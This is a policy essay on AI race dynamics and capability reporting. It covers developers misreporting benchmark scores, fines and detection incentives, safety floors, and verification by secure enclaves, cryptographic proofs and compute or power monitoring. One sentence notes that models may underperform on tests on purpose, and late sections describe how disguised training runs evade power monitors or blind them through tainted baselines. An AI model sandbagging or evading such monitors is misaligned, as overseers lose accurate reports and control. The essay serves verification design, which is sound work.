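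South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and dismantled them around 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the first one thermonuclear, though all six were simpler fission weapons, and credit secrecy with avoiding a race. But when a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert in August 1977, exposure led to diplomacy. Moscow told Washington, and joint pressure stopped the test. South Africa's neighbours also had no means of building a bomb, so their failure to race is weak evidence of what secrecy achieves between nearly equal states.

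The openness in the treaty case differs from the kind Emery-Xu and colleagues describe. Most nuclear powers do not publish their stockpiles. Countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to international inspectors, who check that none of it goes into weapons. Argentina and Brazil, which Emery-Xu and colleagues offer as examples of restraint, stayed outside the treaty until the 1990s and ran enrichment programmes that inspectors could not visit. Military alliances and the threat of sanctions also kept many states from trying to build nuclear weapons. The case does show that governments will report sensitive facts to a body that may use them for only one purpose.

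The history of the atomic bomb, an example Emery-Xu and colleagues use elsewhere, suggests that good information may have little effect once a programme exists. They quote Albert Einstein saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. They say he wrote this to President Roosevelt, but their source is a 1947 *Newsweek* article, published two years after Roosevelt died. By late 1944, American investigators in Europe had learned that Germany was not close to building a bomb. The Manhattan Project continued, and only one of its scientists, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason.

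In both the missile and bomb cases, fear of a hidden rival started the spending, and correct information arrived too late to stop it. This favours reporting early, before budgets and careers depend on the race, and giving the reports to people who do not benefit from alarming findings.

### Evidence that would separate the two arguments

Timing is the most direct evidence. If reports drive racing, new funding, secrecy or military involvement should follow soon after officials learn from them. In the United States, the January 2025 order and the Genesis Mission came when there was no general reporting duty, and the tighter controls of 2026 came after officials had studied powerful models closely. This suggests that informing officials leads to restraint, but the evidence covers one country over two years, and an obvious alternative explanation is that a frightening model prompted the controls.

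It would also help to know whether officials respond to the reports' content. A government is using the reports if it speeds up after bad news and relaxes after good news, but not if it cites both as reasons to go faster. Clayton's report in early 2027 might give a hint, if it explains which test results shaped its recommendations.

Chinese behaviour is the hardest part of this chain to observe. If reports to Washington lead to government programmes that prompt China to accelerate, Chinese planning documents should cite those programmes as a reason, not just the release of a strong American model. A rival that reacts mainly to releases would react whether or not any company had reported to Washington first. Historians could settle much of this decades from now, as they did for the missile gap, but that would be of little help to people designing rules today.

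### Who receives the report and what they may do with it

Clayton's comparison with aviation is useful. American pilots can send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which removes the names and shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration funds the system but does not run it, because pilots would hesitate to report mistakes to the agency that can take away their licences. An AI rule could likewise send raw test results to a civilian body with no stake in winning a race. CAISI was closer to that than the NSA is, though CAISI is part of a department that promotes American industry.

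The NSA's analysts can tell whether a cyber model is dangerous much sooner than a civilian office could, but the same skills make the agency want such a model for itself. A rival will see any NSA access as military access, whatever the agency does with it. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan in May that would have gone further by having the Pentagon lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments.

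Limits on how reports are used could offset part of this. The June order promises developers protections covering use and nondisclosure, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), but the public has not seen how they work. Even strict legal limits can give way under pressure. American law strictly protects census answers, but Congress lifted that protection in 1942, and the Census Bureau helped the government locate Japanese Americans for internment. A promise to use reports only for safety is weakest in a crisis, when it matters most, so not collecting a detail is safer than promising not to use it.

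Whether an agency shares reports with the military probably matters most for a race between states, since rivals fear that sharing most and the agency can least easily undo it. The rule could treat two kinds of information differently. The armed forces have good reason to hear at once about a flaw that a model has found in their own systems, but much less reason to receive running comparisons of American and Chinese models, which turn a safety report into an estimate of the gap between the two countries. The government could publish those terms without revealing anything about any model, and doing so would give Beijing at least one reason not to assume the worst.

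## Why developers may understate or overstate capabilities

A government can use developers' reports to choose between restraining a company and funding it, but only if the reports are accurate. Developers have reasons to make a model look weaker to some audiences and stronger to others.

Understating a capability saves a developer time and money, because a developer that reports a dangerous one may have to delay the release, add safeguards and guard the model's weights more closely. Rivals can also learn from a strong score that a method works and that they need to hurry. The export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026 gave developers another reason to tell the government as little as possible.

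Overstating capabilities brings in money and discourages competitors. Investors pay more for a company that seems to be ahead, and customers prefer to build on the strongest model. A rival that thinks it can't catch up may stop trying. Software companies have long announced products well before they were ready, partly for this reason. Of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995, 60 percent reached the market at least six months after the announcement. Alarming claims about capability can also sway policy by supporting requests for public funds or for export controls on foreign competitors.

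The same company can overstate some capabilities and understate others without contradicting itself, because investors mostly ask how well a model writes code, while regulators ask whether it could help someone make a weapon.

### How a false report moves a rival

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every published capability is true, but their formulas also show how a team would react to a false figure it believed. In the close race from earlier sections, Larkfield has a capability of 0.9, its only rival 0.8, and enmity is 0.5. If both report honestly, Larkfield wins with a safety level of 0.2. A team that believes it trails by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ(1 − e)/e, where e is enmity, so the rival chooses 0.1.

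In the table, one team misreports its capability and the other believes the report. The misreporting team knows both teams' true capabilities and takes as few risks as it can while still winning.

| False report | What the other team believes | Winner | Winner's safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Larkfield leads by 0.1 | Larkfield | 0.2 |
| Larkfield reports 0.7 | The rival leads by 0.1 | Larkfield | 0.3 |
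| Larkfield reports 1.0 | Larkfield leads by 0.2 | Larkfield | 0.3 |
| The rival reports 0.5 | Larkfield leads by 0.4 | The rival | 0.7 |
| The rival reports 0.9 | The teams are level | Larkfield | 0 |

A lie makes the race safer if it makes the gap look wider, because the team that believes it feels less pressure, and more dangerous if it makes the gap look narrower. If Larkfield slightly understates its capability, reporting 0.85, the race looks closer than it is and Larkfield has to cut its safety level to 0.15. The worst case is a laggard that claims to have caught up, because Larkfield then drops all its precautions and a disaster is certain. The claim doesn't help the laggard in the race, so its motive would have to come from elsewhere, for example from investors.

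These effects depend on the other team believing the lie. Since each team knows that the other could gain from lying, it has good reason to ignore any unchecked figure, which returns the race to the private-information case. As before, private information is safer than honest publication when the race is close and more dangerous when the gap is wide.

False reports can undermine agreements to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a firm that speeds up while reporting that it hasn't can avoid detection until it releases its next AI model, which can make breaking the agreement profitable. A firm that exaggerates its progress to impress investors may make its rival think it has broken the agreement when it hasn't. Under a grim trigger, both firms then race permanently.

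### Why hiding a breakthrough can pay

A firm can also understate its progress by saying nothing. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, work out when this is profitable. In their model, two firms compete for a single prize. Each can build the product with existing technology or first look for a new technology that would let it build faster. A firm that finds the new technology can patent it and license it to its rival, or keep it secret.

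Suppose that, on average, building with the old technology takes a year, finding the new one takes six months, and building with it takes another 2.4 months. Firm A has found the new technology. If firm B knows this, it does best to give up research and build with the old technology, which gives it a one-in-six chance of finishing first. If B doesn't know, it keeps researching, and its chance falls to one in seven.

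If A patents the technology, it can charge B a licence fee that leaves B no better off than if it refused the licence. A then gets roughly five sixths of the prize, compared with six sevenths if it keeps the technology secret. But licensing ends the race sooner, which saves A some running costs, so secrecy is better for A only if the prize is large. In this example, always disclosing stops being an equilibrium once the prize exceeds 5.8 years of a firm's spending. That figure assumes that A could keep using its own invention even if B patented it first (the prior-use defence). If this defence succeeds less than three quarters of the time, disclosure can be an equilibrium for a prize of any size.

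The prize in AI is enormous, so Kim and Poggi's model predicts that developers will keep interim breakthroughs secret. A reporting duty could strengthen the motive for secrecy, because a rival could then change course without paying a fee to the firm that made the breakthrough. But firms in the model can conceal breakthroughs but cannot lie about them, and the model includes no dangerous technology. Kim and Poggi count slower innovation as the social cost of secrecy, though someone who fears a race to a dangerous technology might count it as a benefit.

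States hide their strength for a related reason. Suppose two states each decide in secret how much to spend on weapons, then bargain over a dispute and fight if they can't agree. If each could predict the other's strength exactly, they would settle without fighting. But then either could save money by secretly arming less, since the other would settle without testing its strength. So no predictable level of arms can last, and each state does best by keeping the other uncertain of its strength, even though a wrong guess can start a war.

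A state that hides its strength can lose the chance to deter a rival. In 1950, Chinese troops entered North Korea in secret and surprised the American-led forces, but an open entry might have persuaded those forces to stop short of the Chinese border. Khrushchev instead exaggerated Soviet missile strength, which helped provoke the American build-up. A government that receives confidential reports from its own developers could likewise understate or overstate its AI capabilities to a rival state.

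### When honesty pays

Whether a developer reports honestly depends partly on what it would gain from lying, the penalty for lying and the chance of getting caught. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) starts from the standard economic model of law enforcement, in which people break a rule when the benefit exceeds the expected penalty. In this model, if G is the gain from a false report, F the penalty and p the probability that the regulator detects it, a developer does better by reporting honestly only if pF ≥ G.

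This assumes that the liar keeps the gain even if caught. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) studies a state that may secretly break an arms control treaty and gains only if inspectors miss the violation. Honesty then requires pF ≥ (1 − p)G, which is easier to satisfy. A developer whose lie is exposed before the release is in a similar position. If the lie is exposed a year after the release, the developer has already earned the money and may have kept its lead, so the stricter condition applies.

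Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's revenue had passed a rate of $65 billion a year. That is about $178 million a day, or $124,000 a minute. The figure makes a useful yardstick for the maximum fines in three laws:

- California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which such a company earns in about eight minutes.
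- New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* will allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, or about 24 minutes of revenue.
- Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of $65 billion is $1.95 billion, or about eleven days of revenue.

Suppose Larkfield earns $65 billion a year and reporting its score honestly would delay its next model by two weeks. If the model would raise revenue by a tenth and the company never recovers the lost sales, lying is worth about $249 million.

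| Maximum fine | Detection probability needed if Larkfield keeps the gain | Detection probability needed if it loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California, or a first violation in New York) | Impossible: even certain detection is too little | 99.6 percent |
| $3 million (later violations in New York) | Impossible | 98.8 percent |
| $1.95 billion (EU) | 12.8 percent | 11.3 percent |

Lawmakers originally planned larger fines. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million. New York cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, and the New York Law Journal (2025) reports that the governor pressed for lower amounts. But even $30 million is only about four hours of revenue at this rate,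 so the original fines would not have made a lie worth $249 million unprofitable either.

The comparison is rough because the fines are maxima that courts adjust to the severity of the violation, and one misleading account could contain several violations. The EU also counts turnover in the previous financial year, which is much lower for a company growing this fast. If that turnover were a quarter of the current rate, the maximum would fall to about $488 million and the detection probability needed would rise to 51 percent. A fine may also hurt more than its share of revenue suggests, because profit is smaller than revenue.

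Other consequences could matter more than the fine. A developer caught lying could lose customers, face lawsuits from investors, or attract stricter rules. The Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and eleven days of lost sales would cost as much as the maximum fine. Knowingly lying to a US federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and executives would have to serve any sentence themselves. Many employees would also refuse to lie whatever the penalty. The state fines alone give a large developer almost no financial reason to be honest, so these laws rely heavily on its concern for its reputation and on its employees' consciences.

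Raising fines might deter fewer violations than the formula implies, because regulators decide how often to check. Spengler recounts the political scientist George Tsebelis's criticism that large penalties deter only if the probability of detection doesn't depend on the penalty. If inspectors weigh the effort of checking against the value of catching a violator, higher penalties lead them to check less, and the number of violations may not fall.

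Avenhaus models ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. Passengers pay when the chance of an inspection is at least the fare divided by the fine, so with a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, inspectors need to check one passenger in twenty. In the model, inspectors recover their costs from fines. In 1997 the actual inspectors recovered only about half, and Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers had learned to recognise them. A developer that knows which tests an evaluator will run, and when, has a similar advantage.

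### Misleading reports that contain no lie

The inequality fits outright lies best, but a developer can mislead readers without making a false statement. It can choose tests on which its model does badly, test an early version and release a stronger one, or make little effort to draw out what the model can do. Suppose Larkfield's model has a one in five chance of solving each break-in task on any attempt. It scores about 20 percent with one attempt per task and about 89 percent with ten. Larkfield could truthfully publish the first figure. It could also write that the model "did not reach our threshold" without mentioning that it allowed only one attempt per task.

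In April 2025 Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick model scored near the top of LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The score belonged to an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation, and the released version ranked 32nd. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from developers. Meta denied training its models on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" by using different models for different tests.

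A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on the effort put into the test and the version tested. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The released version scored about 10 percent when Epoch AI, which built the test, tried it the following April. Epoch listed possible explanations that involve no dishonesty, including that OpenAI used more computing power and a different set of problems. The released model was also not the one OpenAI had tested in December.

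In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had solved 74.9 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. It disclosed that it had left out 23 tasks it couldn't run. If those tasks count as failures, the score falls to about 71 percent, below the 74.5 percent Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.1.

Other disputes were about timing and wording. In March 2025 Google released a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that it called experimental, and it did not publish the model's safety documentation until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for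 models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and said the wording was ambiguous.

None of these disputes showed that a developer had hidden a dangerous capability, but that is only weak evidence that developers don't hide such capabilities. Anyone can run a released model and catch an inflated coding score. Understated scores for cyberattacks or biological weapons, the false reports that worry regulators most, are much harder to catch because the public version may refuse dangerous requests and outsiders can't test an internal model at all. A developer acting in good faith can also report a score that is too low, because models may themselves underperform on tests.

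A regulator that tries to punish soft misreporting will sometimes accuse an honest developer, because two careful teams can get different scores from the same model. Avenhaus adds such false alarms to his inspection game. If a false accusation can harm an honest party, honesty becomes less attractive, so the inspector has to detect violations more often. But an inspector that never risks a false alarm also never detects anything. The best strategy in his model is to choose a tolerable rate of false alarms, announce it credibly and always inspect. The inspected party then does best by obeying the rules. An AI regulator could likewise announce how far an evaluator's score may differ from the developer's before it opens an investigation.

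### Which remedies would help

False-statement rules make lying illegal but barely cover soft misreporting. Under California's rule, as summarised in PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a large one may not misstate its compliance with its own framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, so a developer that tested half-heartedly could argue that it honestly believed its score. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty section applies only to large developers, so a well-funded laboratory with few customers is bound by the prohibition but cannot be fined under that section.

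The rule also doesn't address exaggerated claims of skill at ordinary tasks, though securities law covers some of them. In 2024 two American investment firms paid a combined $400,000 in penalties for false claims about their use of AI.

A rule could address soft misreporting by requiring developers to publish the version of the model they tested, the date, the number of attempts, the tools the model had and the hours staff spent improving its performance. An auditor can check each of these. Larkfield could still make only one attempt per task, but it would have to say so, and readers could give the score less weight. These details reveal little about how the model works, but they would make the score more useful to rivals too.

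Whistleblowers raise the probability of detection. Suppose forty employees know a model's true score and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting a false one. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 33 percent, well above the 12.8 percent needed to make Larkfield's lie unprofitable under the EU fine. Under California's fine, the lie would be profitable even if detection were certain.

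SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who reported, and brief officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation, a court can shift the burden of proof to the employer and award legal fees. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and the legislature removed contractors from an earlier draft. An outside contractor hired to test a model may therefore know its true score but have no protection under this law.

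Independent audits are the best way to catch weak testing, provided that auditors do their own work to draw out what the model can do. An auditor who repeated Larkfield's test with Larkfield's settings would confirm its 20 percent. A California Assembly committee analysis describes a draft of SB 53 that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement, though the Illinois law does. Munich's inspectors suggest that auditors should announce how often they will test but not when, so that a developer would have to test honestly all year instead of preparing for one date.

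Regulators could also compare reported capabilities with computing records. Cloud providers and data centre operators know roughly how much computation a customer used, so a developer would find it hard to sustain a false claim that it had done no large training run. Regulators could look more closely at a model that used several times as much computation as its predecessor but scored no better, though this wouldn't prove dishonesty, because training runs sometimes fail. Records would be less useful for catching a developer that found a more efficient training method and understated the results, because its computation would look modest too. Records of the computation used for testing would help more in detecting weak testing effort, because ten attempts at each task use about ten times as much as one.

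A regulator can also encourage honesty by reducing the penalty for developers that report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell show that a violator will report itself if the penalty for doing so is no more than pF, its expected penalty for staying silent (the probability of detection times the fine). Setting the reduced penalty at exactly pF deters violations as strongly as before and saves the authority the cost of investigating those who come forward. With a $1 million fine and a 20 percent chance of detection, a developer that discovers its published score was too low would correct it only if the penalty for doing so were $200,000 or less. A regulator could simply waive the penalty for prompt corrections.

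A developer that truthfully reports a dangerous capability loses mainly from the delay and extra duties that follow. If reporting early got Larkfield a three-day review instead of a two-week one, its gain from lying would fall from $249 million to about $53 million. The EU fine would then deter lying at a detection probability of 2.7 percent instead of 12.8 percent. The reward for early reporting should be faster review or less paperwork, because the developer still has to make the model safe. The regulator also has to keep checking developers that come forward, because a developer can report one dangerous capability to get the lighter treatment and understate another. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the regulator can stop checking violators who confess, because a violator either confesses or stays silent.

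## Proving safety without revealing capability

In a close race, even an accurate capability score can make the leader less careful, so catching false reports doesn't remove the danger of disclosure. Developers could instead prove how careful they are. If that proof guaranteed that every developer met a minimum level of safety, the 2013 race model suggests that competitors could know each other's capabilities with much less danger.

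### A safety floor

Armstrong and colleagues did not include a minimum safety level in their model, so the figures below come from an extension of it. As before, Δ is the capability gap between the leader and the laggard, e is enmity, and the leader keeps a safety level of Δ/e when both teams know both capabilities. The extension adds a verified safety floor, f, below which neither team can go.

Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. The laggard can overtake it only by going below s − Δ. If s − Δ is at or below the floor f, the laggard can't do that, so the leader can't lose at any level up to Δ + f. The leader also wins at any level up to Δ/e, because the laggard would rather lose than take the extra risk. The leader gains nothing from taking more risk than it needs to win, so it chooses the larger of Δ/e and Δ + f, capped at 1, which is complete safety.

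In the close race from earlier sections, Larkfield has a capability of 0.9, its rival has 0.8, and enmity is 0.5. Without a floor, Larkfield keeps a safety level of 0.2. With a floor of 0.5, it can keep 0.6, because the rival can then score at most 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which ties Larkfield's 0.9 − 0.6.

The average risk over all races is easiest to calculate for two teams with a capability ceiling of 1, where a gap of Δ has a probability density of 2(1 − Δ). At an enmity of 1 and a floor of 0.5, the leader's risk is 0.5 − Δ if the gap is below 0.5, and zero if it is wider. The average disaster risk is then 5/24, or about 0.21, compared with 0.67 without the floor.

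The floor f also changes which information condition is safer. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams stay at the floor. At an enmity of 1, a team with capability x above f chooses a safety level of x/2 + f²/(2x), capped at 1. The table gives the disaster risk for two teams at that enmity.

| Floor f | Private information, ceiling 1 | Public information, ceiling 1 | Private information, ceiling 2 | Public information, ceiling 2 |
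|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

With a ceiling of 2, publishing capabilities makes the race more dangerous if there is no floor and safer if the floor is 0.25 or higher. A leader that knows the gap can tell exactly how careful it can be without losing its lead, but otherwise it has to allow for a rival close behind. Even with a floor, publication can make a particular close race more dangerous. With a floor of 0.5, Larkfield would keep a safety level of 0.78 if each developer knew only its own capability, and 0.6 if both knew the gap. That drop is much smaller than the one without a floor, from 0.6 to 0.2.

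A floor also makes it less important to estimate enmity, because once f is at least 1 − e, the leader's safety level under public information depends only on the gap and the floor.

These results hold only if the floor can be enforced against every team. If it applied only to Larkfield, the rival would win the close race with a safety level just under 0.4. A developer therefore has good reason to refuse a floor that its competitors can ignore. A safety level of 0.5 must also mean the same thing at every laboratory.

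Verification must also be accurate. If Larkfield relied on the floor and kept a safety level of 0.6, a rival that secretly dropped to 0.49 would win. If inspectors could miss a shortfall of up to 0.1, Larkfield would have to treat the floor as 0.4 and lower its own safety level to 0.5.

### Why a report is weaker than a floor

A safety report shows how careful a developer is, but it doesn't stop anyone from being careless. In a race where each team chooses once, the report can even help a careless rival. Suppose Larkfield truthfully reports a safety level of 0.7 that it can no longer change. Its rival then knows that any safety level below 0.6 will win. Winning with a level just below 0.6 is worth almost 0.6 to the rival, compared with 0.35 if Larkfield wins.

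A report helps only if rivals can respond to it or a regulator can respond on everyone's behalf. Rivals can respond in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where developers move repeatedly, and in Polborn's model, where players choose in turn. If a regulator can stop a developer that reports weak precautions, the report helps enforce a minimum standard for precautions.

### Four ways to check a safety claim

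The methods below differ in whom the outsider has to trust and how much they reveal. None of them proves that a model is safe.

| Method | What it can prove | What rivals might learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site auditors | Staff follow the stated precautions, as far as the auditors can see | Whatever the auditors publish, let slip or take to their next job | Skilled people and long access |
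| Secure hardware | A stated test gave a stated result on a stated model | The result, if anyone publishes it | Legal agreements and code review |
| Cryptographic proofs | The same, without trust in a chip maker | The result, and perhaps the model's general structure | Far more computation than the test itself |
| Compute records | The developer's chips did the work it declared and nothing else | How much computing the developer does, and roughly what kind | Meters, inspectors and unfinished research |

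On-site auditors can already check many precautions without measuring capability. To test Larkfield's claim that it monitors all its internal AI agents, an auditor could ask for a list of the jobs the agents ran on a randomly chosen day and compare it with the monitoring logs. The auditor would probably still see what the agents can do, which is why companies restrict what embedded evaluators publish. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes older solutions to this problem, which relied on secure physical facilities or tight limits on the questions outsiders could ask, and argues that routine scrutiny will need technical infrastructure instead.

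The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes a government team that looks for weaknesses in the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The work is voluntary, so it can help shape a minimum safety standard but can't enforce one.

#### Secure hardware

Secure hardware lets an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights, and hides the evaluator's questions from the developer. A chip sets aside a protected area, called an enclave, and encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software inside the enclave and signs it with a key that only a genuine chip could hold. Outsiders compare this signed statement, called an attestation, with the hash of the software they expected.

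Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the steps of such a test:

1. One side starts an enclave, which gives it the power to switch the enclave off but no other privilege.
2. Both sides check the attestation before they send anything.
3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, along with the code each needs.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can hide parts of its own, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list that can't send data out.
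5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and gives the result to whichever side they agreed on, or to both.

In November 2026 Trask and colleagues reported the first use of this method to run one organisation's secret test on another's proprietary model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) put unused questions from the benchmark maker MLCommons to Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test, on harmful content in the country's national context. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an account by OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software, reports that neither evaluator could see the model's weights and that Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British institute had used only public material,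 including GPT-2, a model from 2019.

The evaluators still had to trust Google, because its cloud service hosted the enclave and another Google service checked the attestation. AVERI also knew and accepted that it could not inspect all the code that ran the model, because some of it was proprietary. The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip, while the strongest models need many chips working together, a setup Trask and colleagues have yet to try.

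Extra computation is no longer the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now take the most effort. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that secure mode slowed Nvidia's newer B200 chips by about 1 to 3 percent when running models and 10 to 13 percent when training them. With badly configured software, the slowdown when running models rose to 30 to 40 percent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and they measured speed but did not test whether the protection holds.

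Earlier prototypes cost much more. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested a small Llama model in an enclave on ordinary processors. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip without the enclave.

Unlike the Google test, their protocol publishes an attestation that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test, and later gives each customer proof that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested. Under a rule requiring this, a developer could not advertise one version's score and release another, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick.

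Attestation can also cover precautions. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that attestation can show a program is running as expected on a machine the verifier can't inspect. Larkfield could use it to prove that its approved monitoring program is running, without publishing any test score. But the attestation would not show whether the program catches anything, so an evaluator would have to test that separately by attacking the monitoring.

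The weakest point is physical access. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes attacks in which someone with physical access to the machine reads the enclave's memory and, on some chips, extracts the signing key and forges attestations. A developer that runs an enclave in its own data centre has this access, so a regulator would do better to use machines that a third party controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that regulators can't rely on attestation from AI chips without further research and development.

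#### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then runs the test and translates every step of the computation into equations. The proof shows that the published answers satisfy those equations for the committed weights, and it keeps the weights secret. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that anyone can check such a proof in seconds or less.

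Producing the proof is the slow part. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights (parameters) takes close to 15 minutes. Since a model makes a pass for every token it writes, *DiFR* (2025) estimated that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days.

Newer systems avoid much of the repeated work by proving a whole answer at once. One of them proves up to 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a model that is tiny by current standards. At that speed, a test of 1,000 questions with 500-token answers would take two days. Xia and colleagues also list a system that handles a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second, which would cut the same test to under three hours. That figure comes from a vendor's blog post and has not been peer-reviewed.

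Developers can generate proofs faster by accepting a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares its method with an earlier system on a 7-billion-parameter model. Proving time falls from 388 seconds to a few milliseconds, but the proof grows from 183 kilobytes to about 1.7 megabytes, and the method relies on an assumption about models instead of a standard cryptographic assumption.

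Some proofs cover training as well as answers. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that the finished model reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs the auditor chooses, without proving each training step. Xia and colleagues report that this takes 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. But they got that figure by adding up separate measurements on artificial data, so it does not show that a complete proof for a real model would be as fast.

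#### Compute records

Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs certify only the model that the developer submits for testing. A developer could hide a more dangerous model, and a safety floor doesn't protect anyone from a model it doesn't cover. Compute records address this gap. The developer declares every job its chips ran, and inspectors check that those jobs account for the chips' full capacity, leaving none for a secret training run.

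*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips issue a receipt for each job. A developer could combine these receipts to prove that no training run passed a compute threshold, without revealing what the jobs were. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests that inspectors hash and timestamp all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. The developer would later have to show that its declared jobs match that traffic.

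Even an honest declaration of training compute may not match the number of operations the chips performed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run that a developer counts as 10²⁵ operations, although its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because they repeated calculations to save memory. An inspector would have to decide whether the undeclared third was repeated calculations or the training of a second model.

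Electrical measurements could check a developer's declared AI workloads without relying on the developer's software. Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current during permitted work (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*). A statistical model flagged current patterns that differed from that record. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in nearly nine hours.

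The method depends on clean recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson added training to 5 percent of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training and gave no sign that it had failed. A trial with declared training would not have exposed the fault, because the monitor still flagged declared training.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the same idea for a whole data centre. Their method detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them. The best disguise they found escaped up to 73 percent of five-minute checks, but over a full day the method caught at least 87 percent of disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computing. No one has tried the method on a real data centre.

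Technical checks cannot yet support a floor on their own. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, judge that until research makes substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around chip features, network taps and power sensors. They think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner because these methods need no new technology. How well the methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the violator.

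### What a safeguard announcement reveals

A developer can keep every test score secret and still reveal a capability through the precautions it takes. Company safety policies call for stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous, so when a developer activates a safeguard, rivals can infer that its model has reached the corresponding level of danger. In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability. Because OpenAI publishes what each level means, competitors learned that such a model was possible and roughly what it could do without seeing its scores.

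A floor that rises with capability has the same problem. If the law required a safety level of 0.5 from ordinary models and 0.8 from critical ones, proof that Larkfield met the higher standard would reveal that it had a critical model.

A verified floor limits the damage. In the earlier threshold example, the regulator's announcement raises the average disaster risk from 44 to 78 percent without a floor, and from 26 to 48 percent with a verified floor of 0.5.

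Developers could reveal less about their capabilities by applying safeguards early. Suppose rivals think there is a 20 percent chance that Larkfield has a dangerous capability. If Larkfield activates a safeguard only when it has the capability, rivals will be certain that it does once it announces the safeguard. If it also activates the safeguard for half of the models that lack the capability, they will put the chance at one in three. If it activates the safeguard for every model above a certain size, they learn nothing from the announcement. But Larkfield then pays for precautions that many of its models don't need.

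Uniform reports would remove other clues about capability. Every developer would file the same form on the same dates, whether or not anything had changed, so the timing and length of a report would reveal nothing. For the most sensitive line, an enclave could compare the test result with the floor and release only "met" or "not met". This works best if most developers pass, because a single failure would draw attention to the model that failed.

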